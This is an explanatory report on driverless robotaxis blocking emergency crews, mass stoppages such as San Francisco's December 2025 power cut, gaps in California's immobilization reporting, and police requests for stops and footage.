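The city assumed that it was missing many incidents because Cruise's commercial cars ran mainly at night, when few people were around to call. That is plausible, and it means the percentages may partly reflect where the witnesses were, since a car stuck on a quiet residential street at 3 a.m. is less likely to prompt a call than one in front of a bus. The city also could not calculate a rate per mile because the companies kept their mileage confidential. It acknowledged that Waymo might have drawn fewer complaints because it was driving less.

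On September 23, 2022, five Cruise cars blocked Mission Street in both directions, holding up a bus with 45 passengers for at least 13 minutes. A week later, a Cruise car narrowly missed a light rail train with 140 passengers and stopped across both tracks for about seven minutes. SFMTA noted that a human driver who made the same mistake would probably have reversed out of the way. Cruise had suggested that such stops were appropriate and safe, but the city replied that avoiding a crash by stopping does not show that the car drove safely if the car created the danger.

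The city complained that some cars obstructed firefighters by stopping and others by failing to stop. In April 2022, a stationary Cruise car blocked a fire engine on its way to a major fire. That June, another Cruise car ran over a fire hose in use. In January 2023, firefighters trying to keep a Cruise car off their hoses could not stop it until they shattered a front window.

By August 2023, the city had received almost 600 incident reports since driverless service began, according to *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by the city's fire, police and transport officials. That total covers all kinds of incident, so comparing it with the 92 blocked lanes can't show a trend. The fire department had also logged about 50 written reports of interference in 2023 alone, which it sorted into five types. In two, a stationary car blocked a route to an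 emergency or the entrance of a fire station. In the other three, a moving car drove into an operation, touched or nearly touched people or equipment, or behaved unpredictably nearby. A rule that made robotaxis stop more readily would help with the last three types but could worsen the first two.

Activists also deliberately immobilized some robotaxis in 2023, according to the California State Assembly.

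### How Cruise and Waymo answered

The CPUC called both companies to a public meeting on August 7, 2023, three days before its vote on their expansion. In the CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), Prashanthi Raman, Cruise's vice president of global government affairs, said the company did not track "unexpected stops" because its cars stopped whenever that was the safest thing to do. Cruise counted only cars that got stuck and needed someone to collect them. It counted 177 between January 1 and July 18, or nearly one a day, and 26 of them had a passenger on board.

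Raman put the rate at one retrieval per 11,500 miles, improving to one per 30,000 in June. The figure for retrievals with a passenger, one per 79,000 miles, can be reproduced only by dividing the 26 cases into all 2.1 million miles, including those the cars drove empty. It therefore understates how often a passenger could expect to get stuck.

About 17% of the retrievals, or some 30 cars, happened because remote staff had told a car to stop too early. Raman attributed this to excessive caution and said that Cruise was addressing it through better training. After the crash two months later, even more caution seems desirable, but an operator under pressure to reduce retrievals will teach its staff to keep cars moving.

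A Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *Robotaxis may start charging fares 24/7 in San Francisco* that the company's cars met first responders more than 100 times a day, and that in the overwhelming majority of cases the crews didn't notice them. Even if only one encounter in a thousand went badly, that would still be one every ten days. Waymo also said that it responded to an unresponsive car in 10 minutes on average. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, answered that that delay could be catastrophic if the car was in a crew's way, since a fire can double in size in one minute.

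### The immobilization report

At the time, California required neither company to report these stops. Operators testing their cars had to file an annual disengagement report, which listed each time the system failed or a test driver had to take over, but companies in commercial service were exempt. The DMV learned of blocked streets from the news and social media.

The regulations of April 2026 abolished the disengagement report. In its place, operators report immobilizations, system failures in which a test driver took over, and total miles driven, plus hard braking if they are testing. The immobilization report applies to both test and commercial cars. The California State Assembly lists these fields:

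| Field | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of the road | Whether cars get stuck where traffic is fast | How busy the road was |
| Minutes until a human drove the car, on the scene or remotely | How quickly the operator clears a lane | How many people were held up |
| Efforts to move the car before that | Whether remote staff tried first | Whether they caused the stop |
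| Whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or first responder | How often crews meet a stuck car | What the delay cost them |
| Whether it interfered with an emergency scene | How often cars get stuck at fires and crashes | Cars that drove through the scene and left |
| Whether it stopped on rail tracks | The most dangerous places to get stuck | Cars that held up a train and then drove on |
| Whether several of the operator's cars were involved at once | Faults that affect more than one car | How many cars |

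These reports and the mileage can be used to calculate a rate for each operator and to see how long its cars block the road. San Francisco had asked for both in January 2023. The city also wanted the location of every stop, but the Assembly's list includes neither location nor cause, so the form would not have shown that remote staff caused 17% of Cruise's retrievals.

The larger gap is in the definition of an immobilization, which covers only cars that a person has to retrieve or drive. If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine for ten minutes and then moves off on a remote assistant's advice, the stop is not counted, although the crew has lost just as much time. A stop may also go uncounted when Waymo uses its tool for making a stuck car creep out of its lane, because the company classes the tool as assistance and not as remote driving. Getting better at freeing cars remotely is welcome, but it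 means an operator can report fewer immobilizations even if its cars stop in the road just as often.

The definition could exclude even cars in the Assembly's own example. The Assembly cites the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 as a case of immobilization, but adds that the Waymo cars eventually completed their trips. Any car that did so without a human driver would fall outside the definition.

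## When many cars stop at once

Most of the blocked lanes San Francisco counted in 2022 involved a single robotaxi. During the power cut of December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in 11 hours. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which units that seem separate fail together because they depend on something they share. The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so an unfamiliar scene tends to affect all of them in the same way. They also reach remote staff over the same mobile networks and wait for help from the same few dozen people.

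An example with invented numbers shows why this is easy to overlook. Suppose 800 cars drive around the clock in one city, and each gets stuck for ten minutes once in every 1,000 hours. If they get stuck independently, the chance that any car is stuck at a given moment is about one in eight, and the chance that two or more are is less than 1%. If a shared fault also stops 200 cars at the same time for ten minutes once a year, the fleet's total stuck time rises by only 3%, so its rate of stops per mile barely changes.

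### The evening of December 20

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out the traffic lights there. The CPUC later asked what had happened to the robotaxis. Waymo (2026) submitted its answers on January 30. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the city's account on behalf of the agency and the city's emergency, fire and police departments.

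Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a Waymo blog post published three days after the power cut, says the company introduced this check early on out of caution and that it had worked in smaller outages. Waymo had 829 cars driving in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. on December 20.

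The times below come from the two filings and from a San Francisco Chronicle article about the mayor's text messages, republished as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026):

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals go dark, by Waymo's account |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to call cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
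| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets; a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city messages operators to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car fully blocking Grant Avenue |
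| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

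Waymo's filing describes no notable trouble at dark signals in the first few hours. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, remembered problems beginning almost immediately. Both accounts could be accurate, since a few stuck cars can cause problems for a dispatcher without being noticeable in the figures for a fleet of hundreds.

### What the 1,593 stops include

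The CPUC defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo logged 1,593 of these events, or about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area.

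In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 of the other cars. The company knew of two more that first responders had moved, but the city found at least four incidents in which its own crews had moved a car. Under the DMV's current definition of an immobilization, Waymo would have to report only about one in 25 of the stops.

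The total is an imperfect measure of blocked streets. Waymo pointed out that it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or by another stationary vehicle. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) objected that it leaves out stops of less than two minutes, although a much shorter stall can back up traffic at an intersection without lights. The alliance also noted that Waymo had not disclosed the number of confirmation requests, the response times, how many cars stalled at intersections, or how long the average and longest stops lasted. The durations would be especially useful because the total counts a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop equally.

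Waymo's blog post stressed a more favourable number, the more than 7,000 dark signals its cars crossed that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no two-minute wait. But a trip across the blacked-out area could involve many dark signals, and a car with a 5% chance of stalling at each one has a 40% chance of stalling at least once in ten signals.

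Waymo at first refused to publish even the total. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) records a hearing on January 9 at which the judge asked whether the raw number was confidential. Waymo's lawyer said it was, because anyone who combined it with a map of the dark signals could work out how intensively the company used its fleet. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily disclosed the number but still claimed confidentiality for its regular quarterly reports.

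### Blocked crews and a busy hotline

Fire department records identify three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. At the substation, firefighters had to move a car to make room for more units. The ambulance bound for Natoma and 7th Streets arrived 40 minutes late. City staff first called Waymo about the car in its way at 5:28 p.m., and at 5:55 they were still asking when a field team would come. Near Grant Avenue, the first fire crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit that was heading there.

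At the January hearing, Waymo's lawyer described the stops in front of emergency vehicles as "of short duration". The company was still reviewing its logs, but the description doesn't fit a 40-minute delay to an ambulance.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which took two hours and 36 minutes in all. According to SFMTA's filing, the dispatcher on the 53-minute call was on hold for most of it, while Carroll later described the whole call as time on hold. The other 30 calls averaged about three and a half minutes. Dispatchers had little time to spare because the city received 3,978 emergency calls that day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis, compared with the usual 2,785.

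The hotline is meant for cars that need more help than they are getting. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from the cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. The same surge therefore disrupted both the cars' usual source of help and its backup.

An earlier, smaller warning came on June 8, 2025, when the city activated its emergency centre and sent operators several messages telling them to avoid certain areas. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

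In the ten hours from 2 p.m. on December 20, the city identified 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city thinks the true number was much higher, because its staff prioritized running the service over filing reports. It also acknowledges it can't easily separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

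### Who took the cars off the road

Mayor Daniel Lurie said two days later that he had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately. "They complied," Lurie added, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its filing, Waymo doesn't mention the mayor and says it suspended service because of slow responses and congestion. At a city hearing in March, the company also said that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

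The text messages don't show who prompted the withdrawal. Lurie's first message came nine minutes before the suspension, and he soon asked about the state of the whole fleet. The mayor and Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, also spoke by phone, but the published messages don't give the time of the call. At 8:24 p.m., after the call, Mawakana wrote that the reported locations had been clear since before 7, and apologised that nobody had told the mayor. Lurie then asked whether the cars were off the roads completely, so it seems he still wasn't sure two and a half hours after the suspension.

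Mayor Lurie may have hurried the decision, but Waymo had started calling cars back at 3 p.m. because its own buildings had no power. Lurie could only ask, because the state rather than the city regulates robotaxis.

After suspending service, Waymo let passengers finish their trips, had its other cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Returning cars had to get through the same traffic as everyone else, and a widely shared video showed Waymo cars jammed outside the depot at 14th and Folsom Streets. Mawakana told the mayor that pulling over might be better than driving back in such congestion.

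Service returned on Sunday, except where the power was still out. Fortune reported that it resumed in the afternoon, while Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, reported that Waymo announced the return at 7 p.m.

### How the queue grows

Waymo hasn't disclosed how many requests it received that evening or how many people were answering them, so every number in this calculation except the 829 cars is an assumption.

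Suppose 70 remote assistants are on duty and each takes one minute to handle a request. If 100 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait about 8.6 minutes (600 ÷ 70).

This simple version overstates the backlog for a fleet of limited size. A waiting car doesn't reach the next dark signal, so it sends no new request. If 829 moving cars send 100 requests a minute, each car sends one about every 8.3 minutes. Once about 180 cars are waiting and another 70 are getting answers, the cars still moving send only 70 requests a minute. The assistants can keep up with that rate, so the wait settles at about 2.6 minutes.

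But waiting cars block other cars. An assistant may answer a request from the fifth car in a line while the four in front are still waiting, and the fifth car may have to send another request once the road clears. If this doubles the staff time per request to two minutes, the same staff can handle only 35 requests a minute, and the wait becomes about five times as long.

| Assumed case | Requests cleared per minute | Cars waiting | Wait |
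|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests a minute, after 20 minutes | 70 | 600 and rising | 8.6 minutes |
| 829 cars, one minute of work per request | 70 | About 180 | 2.6 minutes |
| 829 cars, two minutes of work per request | 35 | About 470 | 13.4 minutes |
| 829 cars, one minute of work, 90 assistants | 89 | Very few | Close to zero |

In the second case, either adding 20 assistants or cutting requests per car by about a quarter would almost eliminate the wait. The queue stays short until requests exceed what the staff can clear, and then it grows quickly. That fits Waymo's account of an afternoon without notable trouble, followed by long delays from about 5 p.m.

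### Smith's diagnosis and Koopman's

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first. This is difficult if the operator treats each car separately rather than as part of a larger system. Smith had seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and argues that they can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

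In the assumed queue of 600 cars, the order in which assistants answer could make a large difference. If the cars stand in 60 lines of ten, 70 assistants can answer the car at the front of every line within a minute. If they answer in order of arrival, a front car may wait more than eight minutes, with nine others stuck behind it. Lines of that length did form; a photograph in the Taxi Workers Alliance's filing shows at least ten Waymo cars in a row near Broadway and Powell Street. One answer about a dark intersection might also be enough for every car in the line, if the system could pass it on.

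Smith presented this as speculation, and also suggested that the cars might have rejected everything the assistants proposed or that the power cut might have knocked out wireless communications. A Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, but in its January filing the company mentioned only the volume of requests. A complete loss of contact is unlikely, because the company could direct its fleet to pull over. A weak connection could still have made each request take longer, with the same effect on the queue as doubling the work.

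Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune. The problem seemed to him to be that Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, not a fault in their software, since they had stopped and asked for help as designed. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

The timeline supports him, because Waymo was already calling cars back at 3 p.m., when its remote staff were still keeping up, but it kept serving passengers for almost three more hours. Suspending service at 3 p.m. would have inconvenienced many riders if the power had returned by 4, as Waymo may have expected, but far fewer cars would have needed help at the worst moment. Better sorting of requests would have shortened the jam, but an earlier suspension might have prevented most of it.

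Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge." Missy Cummings disagreed, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time." Smith and Matthew Wansley, another law professor, had already called for emergency plans that accounted for remote assistants and retrieval crews being overwhelmed.

Smith also questioned whether a car that waits this way should be classed as level 4. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith would arguably put it at level 3, at which a human must be ready to take over. For four years Smith has urged SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Depending on the standard, a car waiting in the middle of an intersection might no longer qualify.

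### What Waymo changed

Three Waymo managers answered questions on March 2, 2026, at a hearing of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, said "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, so that it can act sooner. It has also given its hotline staff more training, set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first, and promised a line that stays open during large events. Its main change to the cars lets it tell the fleet about a regional power cut. Chinmay Jain, another Waymo manager, explained that cars that receive the message can cross dark intersections without asking remote staff (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December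 power outage*).

In the assumed queue, this would help more than hiring because it removes most of the requests. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, made a similar argument in defense of the cars in January, saying they would have avoided the jams if they could have driven on without the extra check. But without that check, a car that mistakes a working red light for a dead one during an outage will stop, wait its turn and then go, and there may be no human to catch the error.

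The managers declined to tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity for emergencies. Cooper had no figure for the extra staff hired to handle surges. He also wouldn't commit to linking Waymo's software to the city's messages about areas to avoid. The committee could not order the company to do any of this, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record only that the committee voted to mark the hearing "heard and filed".

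San Francisco has asked the CPUC and the DMV to require operators to prepare emergency plans scaled to their fleet size and test them in joint exercises with local agencies. The city also wants data on the number, duration and location of stops. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) also raises a problem with cars that have no steering wheel or pedals. The city's emergency crews have moved many stalled robotaxis by getting in and driving them, but a car without controls would need a tow truck, and in a mass stoppage there might not be enough tow trucks.

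### Mass stoppages with other causes

Cruise's cars had also stalled in groups, though much smaller ones. Five blocked Mission Street in September 2022, for example, and Cruise cars got stuck at intersections again in August 2023. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a City and County of San Francisco presentation from that month, criticized Cruise for not disclosing how long its unexpected stops lasted. Waymo withheld the same information from the supervisors in 2026.

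The largest stoppage reported outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer told Reuters (2026) that the outage had affected at least 100 cars, and police attributed it to a "system failure". *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reported that some passengers were stranded for hours. Police knew of no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

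San Francisco's stoppage began with a fire at a power company. If the police were right, Wuhan's began inside Baidu's own system, so better handling of dark traffic lights would not have prevented it. In late April, Baidu had still not explained the cause, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report that regulators had stopped issuing new permits. The halt kept Baidu and its competitors from adding cars or entering new cities. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the report.

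San Francisco had its second mass stoppage on July 4, 2026, during the fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reported that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. The traffic lights were working this time, but the cars had trouble with crowds and heavy traffic. Mayor Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that operators should have to prove they can handle such conditions before deploying their cars.

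Several of the cars stuck in the gridlock ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). A remote assistant can't move a car with a flat battery, however quickly they answer its request.

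## Police and fire requests about a single car

During San Francisco's power cut, the city's dispatchers repeatedly phoned Waymo to get cars out of the way. These were safety requests, meaning requests for a car to stop, move or keep clear. Police also make investigative requests to robotaxi companies about a passenger, a suspect or a recording.

When an officer wants a robotaxi stopped or moved, it helps to ask whether the request would still make sense if the car were empty. A robotaxi outside a fire station has to move even if it is empty, whereas stopping one so that police can question a passenger only makes sense if someone is on board.

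### What an operator must provide

California (2024) wrote its rules for safety requests into section 38751(b) of the Vehicle Code, which took effect on July 1, 2026. The subdivision doesn't mention suspects, witnesses or recordings. It gives emergency officials these ways to deal with a driverless car:

| Channel | Who may use it | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Dispatchers, police, firefighters and medics | An answer within 30 seconds, at any hour when a car is on a public road, at no cost to public agencies |
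| Voice link in the car | The same officials, when they are near the car | A remote worker on the line within 30 seconds of the request |
| Override system, if the car has one | Police and firefighters, in an emergency | Access to the system and training in how to use it |

The last row does not include paramedics. The California DMV counts emergency medical staff as first responders, so they can use the phone line and the voice link, but the law guarantees override access only to law enforcement and firefighters. An ambulance crew blocked by a robotaxi has to go through the company or wait for police or firefighters.

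Whoever answers must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because the law joins these abilities with "or", an operator could argue that one is enough. The DMV's rules weaken that argument by requiring every remote assistant to be able to immobilize the car.

The person answering the phone line must also have "situational awareness" of all the operator's cars on public roads. This presumably means being able to look up any car's position and condition quickly, since nobody can watch thousands of cars at once. Without that ability, an officer could get through in 30 seconds and then spend several minutes explaining which of five identical cars is in the way.

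Only the override lets an officer act without going through the company's employee. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may not have an override that lets the officer drive it away.

The law sets no fine for a late answer and doesn't require operators to publish their answering times. But the DMV may not renew or reinstate a permit, or approve an expansion of the operational design domain, unless the operator certifies that it complies fully with subdivision (b). Keeping a log of answering times could help a fire chief who thinks the company answers too slowly.

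The subdivision also doesn't explain how the employee should check that a caller is a police officer. At the scene, the car's cameras may show a uniform, but on the phone the employee has only the caller's word and perhaps a number. An operator that insists on proof will use up time the 30-second rule was meant to save.

### Learning a different procedure for each company

Officers need to know about these channels to use them, so each operator writes a first responder interaction plan, which tells police, firefighters and medics how to deal with its cars. California operators must now update their plans every year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

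Texas required such a plan for carrying passengers from the end of May 2026, as The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) reported beforehand. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked the new rules to past cases of robotaxis blocking first responders.

Police and fire crews have more to remember with each company that arrives. By March 2026, Tesla, Volkswagen and Zoox were all testing cars in Austin, where Waymo already carried passengers. San Antonio had given its police and firefighters a quick-reference guide that covers unresponsive cars, contacting the company, and directing cars away from a scene. Dallas was still working out its procedures. The city's April memo, *Launch of Tesla Robotaxi Services* (2026), refers to two more documents, Tesla's interaction plan and its emergency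 response guide.

A shared procedure would be easier to learn than four separate ones. The California law partly provides one by requiring the same two ways to talk to every company, but the override can still work differently in each model of car.

### Austin, March 1, 2026

A gunman killed three people and injured 15 on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas, early on a Sunday morning. The timeline below combines city officials' testimony at an April 29 hearing, as reported by The Austin Chronicle, with a description of a bystander's video from Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*.

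| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:58 a.m. | The first 911 call comes in |
| About 2:06 a.m. | A Waymo car stops in the middle of Nueces Street and blocks an ambulance, which finds another route |
| 30 seconds into the video | A police officer arrives and scans a QR code on the car to contact Waymo |
| About 1 minute into the video | The officer gets into the front seat |
| Nearly 2 minutes into the video | The officer, in contact with Waymo, has switched off the driving system and driven the car into a parking garage |
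| Minutes later | Four or five Waymo cars stand at Sixth and Guadalupe Streets, with ambulances backing up behind them |
| After several minutes of hand signals | Emergency crews contact Waymo's remote staff, and the cars move |

Waymo told Axios that the episode on Nueces Street lasted less than three minutes. The video covers almost two of them, so the car had been in the way for up to about a minute before filming began. Police and paramedics responded to the shooting within 57 seconds, according to the police chief's testimony reported by KUT News (2026).

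Waymo said the car was attempting a U-turn because the road ahead was blocked (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin 6th Street shooting*). Bystanders pleaded with the car to go, then discussed getting in to move it themselves. Koopman told Axios that people are very good at muddling through unfamiliar situations, where machine learning does worst.

An officer responding to a mass shooting needed about 90 seconds to clear the street of a stopped Waymo. Reaching the company and getting into the car took only about 30 of those seconds, so California's time limit would have made little difference here. In ABC13's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*, the officer uses some of that time to tell Waymo's operator that the car has to move because of an active shooter.

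City officials said the blockage on Nueces Street didn't affect patients' care or the overall response. The trouble at Sixth and Guadalupe drew less attention but looks more serious, because it held up several ambulances and lasted longer. Firefighters had set up an ambulance corridor there. Matt Holmes, a battalion chief, told the hearing that firefighters and police had tried for several minutes to wave the Waymo cars south while the traffic light cycled several times. Waymo's figure of under three minutes doesn't include any of this time.

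Lieutenant William White testified that Austin police had noticed since July 2023 that the cars struggled with human traffic control and followed traffic lights more than the officers directing them. A firefighter with no time to spare might do better to phone the company before trying hand signals, although a larger emergency geofence could have kept these cars away from the corridor.

California's immobilization reports would probably include the car on Nueces Street, which one ambulance drove around. If the cars at Sixth and Guadalupe drove off by themselves, the reports would omit them, even though several ambulances queued behind those cars.

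### Who moves a stuck car

An officer who has to move a robotaxi is unavailable for the emergency. Emergency crews in San Francisco have often had to drive the cars themselves. In Dallas, after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building, a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews, according to DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. The crews are in effect retrieving cars for the company, and they reach them sooner than its staff because they are already there.

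Paige Ellis, a member of Austin's city council, called contacting remote assistance a poor use of police and medics' time in an emergency. Firefighters also can't simply drive the cars out of the way. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurized water. Holmes said this compromised the firefighters' tactics and safety.

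Waymo didn't send anyone to the April hearing. The agenda, City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026), lists speakers from the police, fire and ambulance services and the transport department, but none from an operator. Waymo told The Austin Chronicle that it had answered all questions about the event and given city and state officials a detailed, confidential account, including planned improvements to its emergency procedures. The company also offers training to first responders where it operates.

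The training has some value. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas transport safety campaign group, pointed out that a police officer could get into the car and move it, which hadn't been possible four years earlier. A conventional car whose driver had run away would need a tow truck. But a taxi with its driver still inside is the fairer comparison, and the driver would usually have moved it without taking up an officer's time.

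Training crews also makes them responsible for a problem that the company should address. The cars at Sixth and Guadalupe moved once someone had contacted Waymo, so the remote staff were able to help but apparently didn't know they needed to. If a company noticed that five of its cars were standing in front of ambulances, crews might not have to call. Every time a police officer or firefighter moves a car, the operator doesn't have to send its own roadside staff.

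In July 2026, the federal auto safety regulator, NHTSA, said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded that the companies fix the problem (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

### Requests for recordings

A Waymo car has as many as 29 cameras, according to NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), so it may film a crime as it drives past. In 2025, video from a Waymo helped Los Angeles police investigate a hit-and-run. Critics objected that the authorities were using the fleet for mobile surveillance. That year, demonstrators in Los Angeles vandalized Waymo cars, apparently because they feared the police could use the recordings, although NPR found no evidence that this had happened.

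Police might also want data other than video. Waymo's privacy policy lists the passenger's phone number, device identifiers, and logs of app use. Together with a booking, these could help identify someone whose face the cameras did not capture.

Waymo generally requires a warrant or court order before it hands over video. A judge can issue a search warrant only after finding probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, while some other court orders require less. Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* noted this distinction but still found the company's position remarkable, since most technology companies hand over what police ask for.

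Waymo's policy, quoted in KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026), also allows it to share certain data with law enforcement to meet legal requirements and to protect the safety of passengers and others. The company can therefore insist on a warrant for data about a past crime and still call the police about danger its staff see as it happens.

A search warrant can produce little evidence, as it did after a burglary in San Francisco. In January 2026, someone stole a large haul of activewear from a yoga studio in the Marina District and left in a Waymo, which police called the city's first reported case of its kind (Maxwell, 2026, *Suspected Thief Flees Scene In Waymo With Stolen Goods*). Police obtained a warrant for the video and the rider's details. By then the video from inside the car was no longer available, and the footage from outside showed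 only blurred faces (Jerkovich, 2026, *Bandit escapes in Waymo in first-of-its-kind heist, San Francisco cops say*). In June, police still hadn't announced an arrest.

In practice, how long Waymo kept the cabin video mattered more than the warrant, which was supposed to balance the investigation against the passengers' privacy. If police could have had the recording preserved while they applied for the warrant, a judge could have decided whether they should see it while it still existed. If the company keeps no clear copy, the blurring is a stronger protection than a promise to demand paperwork, because no order can recover clear footage that the company doesn't have.

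Police around Phoenix have encountered the same policy. In *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026), the Phoenix Focal, a small local outlet, found from police records that most hit-and-runs involving Waymo cars there go unsolved and that officers repeatedly requested video that never arrived. Waymo cited privacy, but that argument is weaker here than in most cases, because the company's own car was in the collision and the most useful footage may show only another vehicle's number plate.

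Google publishes a combined count of government requests for user data across all its platforms. In the first half of 2025, it received nearly 290,000 requests worldwide and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. Because there is no separate figure for Waymo, nobody outside the company can tell how often police request robotaxi footage or how often they get it.

### The car that stopped for the police in San Mateo

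At about 2:10 p.m. on July 6, 2026, a Waymo employee phoned the police in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, to report that two passengers seemed drunk and were shooting from their car. Police spokesperson Jeanine Luna said Waymo disabled the car for the police (Phan, 2026, *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns*). The company told the passengers that the car was having trouble, which gave officers time to get into position.

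The passengers were two 15-year-old boys with alcohol and a toy gun that fires soft water beads and appeared to have been painted over. Waymo's caller had described the boys passing a black firearm with a visible recoil back and forth and hiding it from passersby. 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens for Allegedly Drinking* describes a police video in which several officers approach with guns drawn. Police released the boys to their parents and asked Waymo for the cabin footage, which would help determine any charges.

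Under the empty-car question, this counts as a request about people, since nobody would have stopped an empty car. But the reported danger was serious enough to act on. Even a toy gun can injure people when fired from a moving car, and the employee had reason to think it wasn't a toy. Security expert Bruce Schneier compared watching the cabin to a taxi driver checking the rear-view mirror. The comparison is reasonable for noticing trouble, though a taxi driver can also turn around and ask what the passengers are holding. Here, a misread video image led armed police to surround two children.

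Published accounts differ on who decided to stop the car and when. NPR reported that Waymo disabled the car and contacted the police. In the police department's post and Luna's account, the call came before the stop. Ding (2026), in *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo*, reported that Waymo pulled the car over into a parking lot and told officers it was doing so. None of these accounts describes a police order to stop the car.

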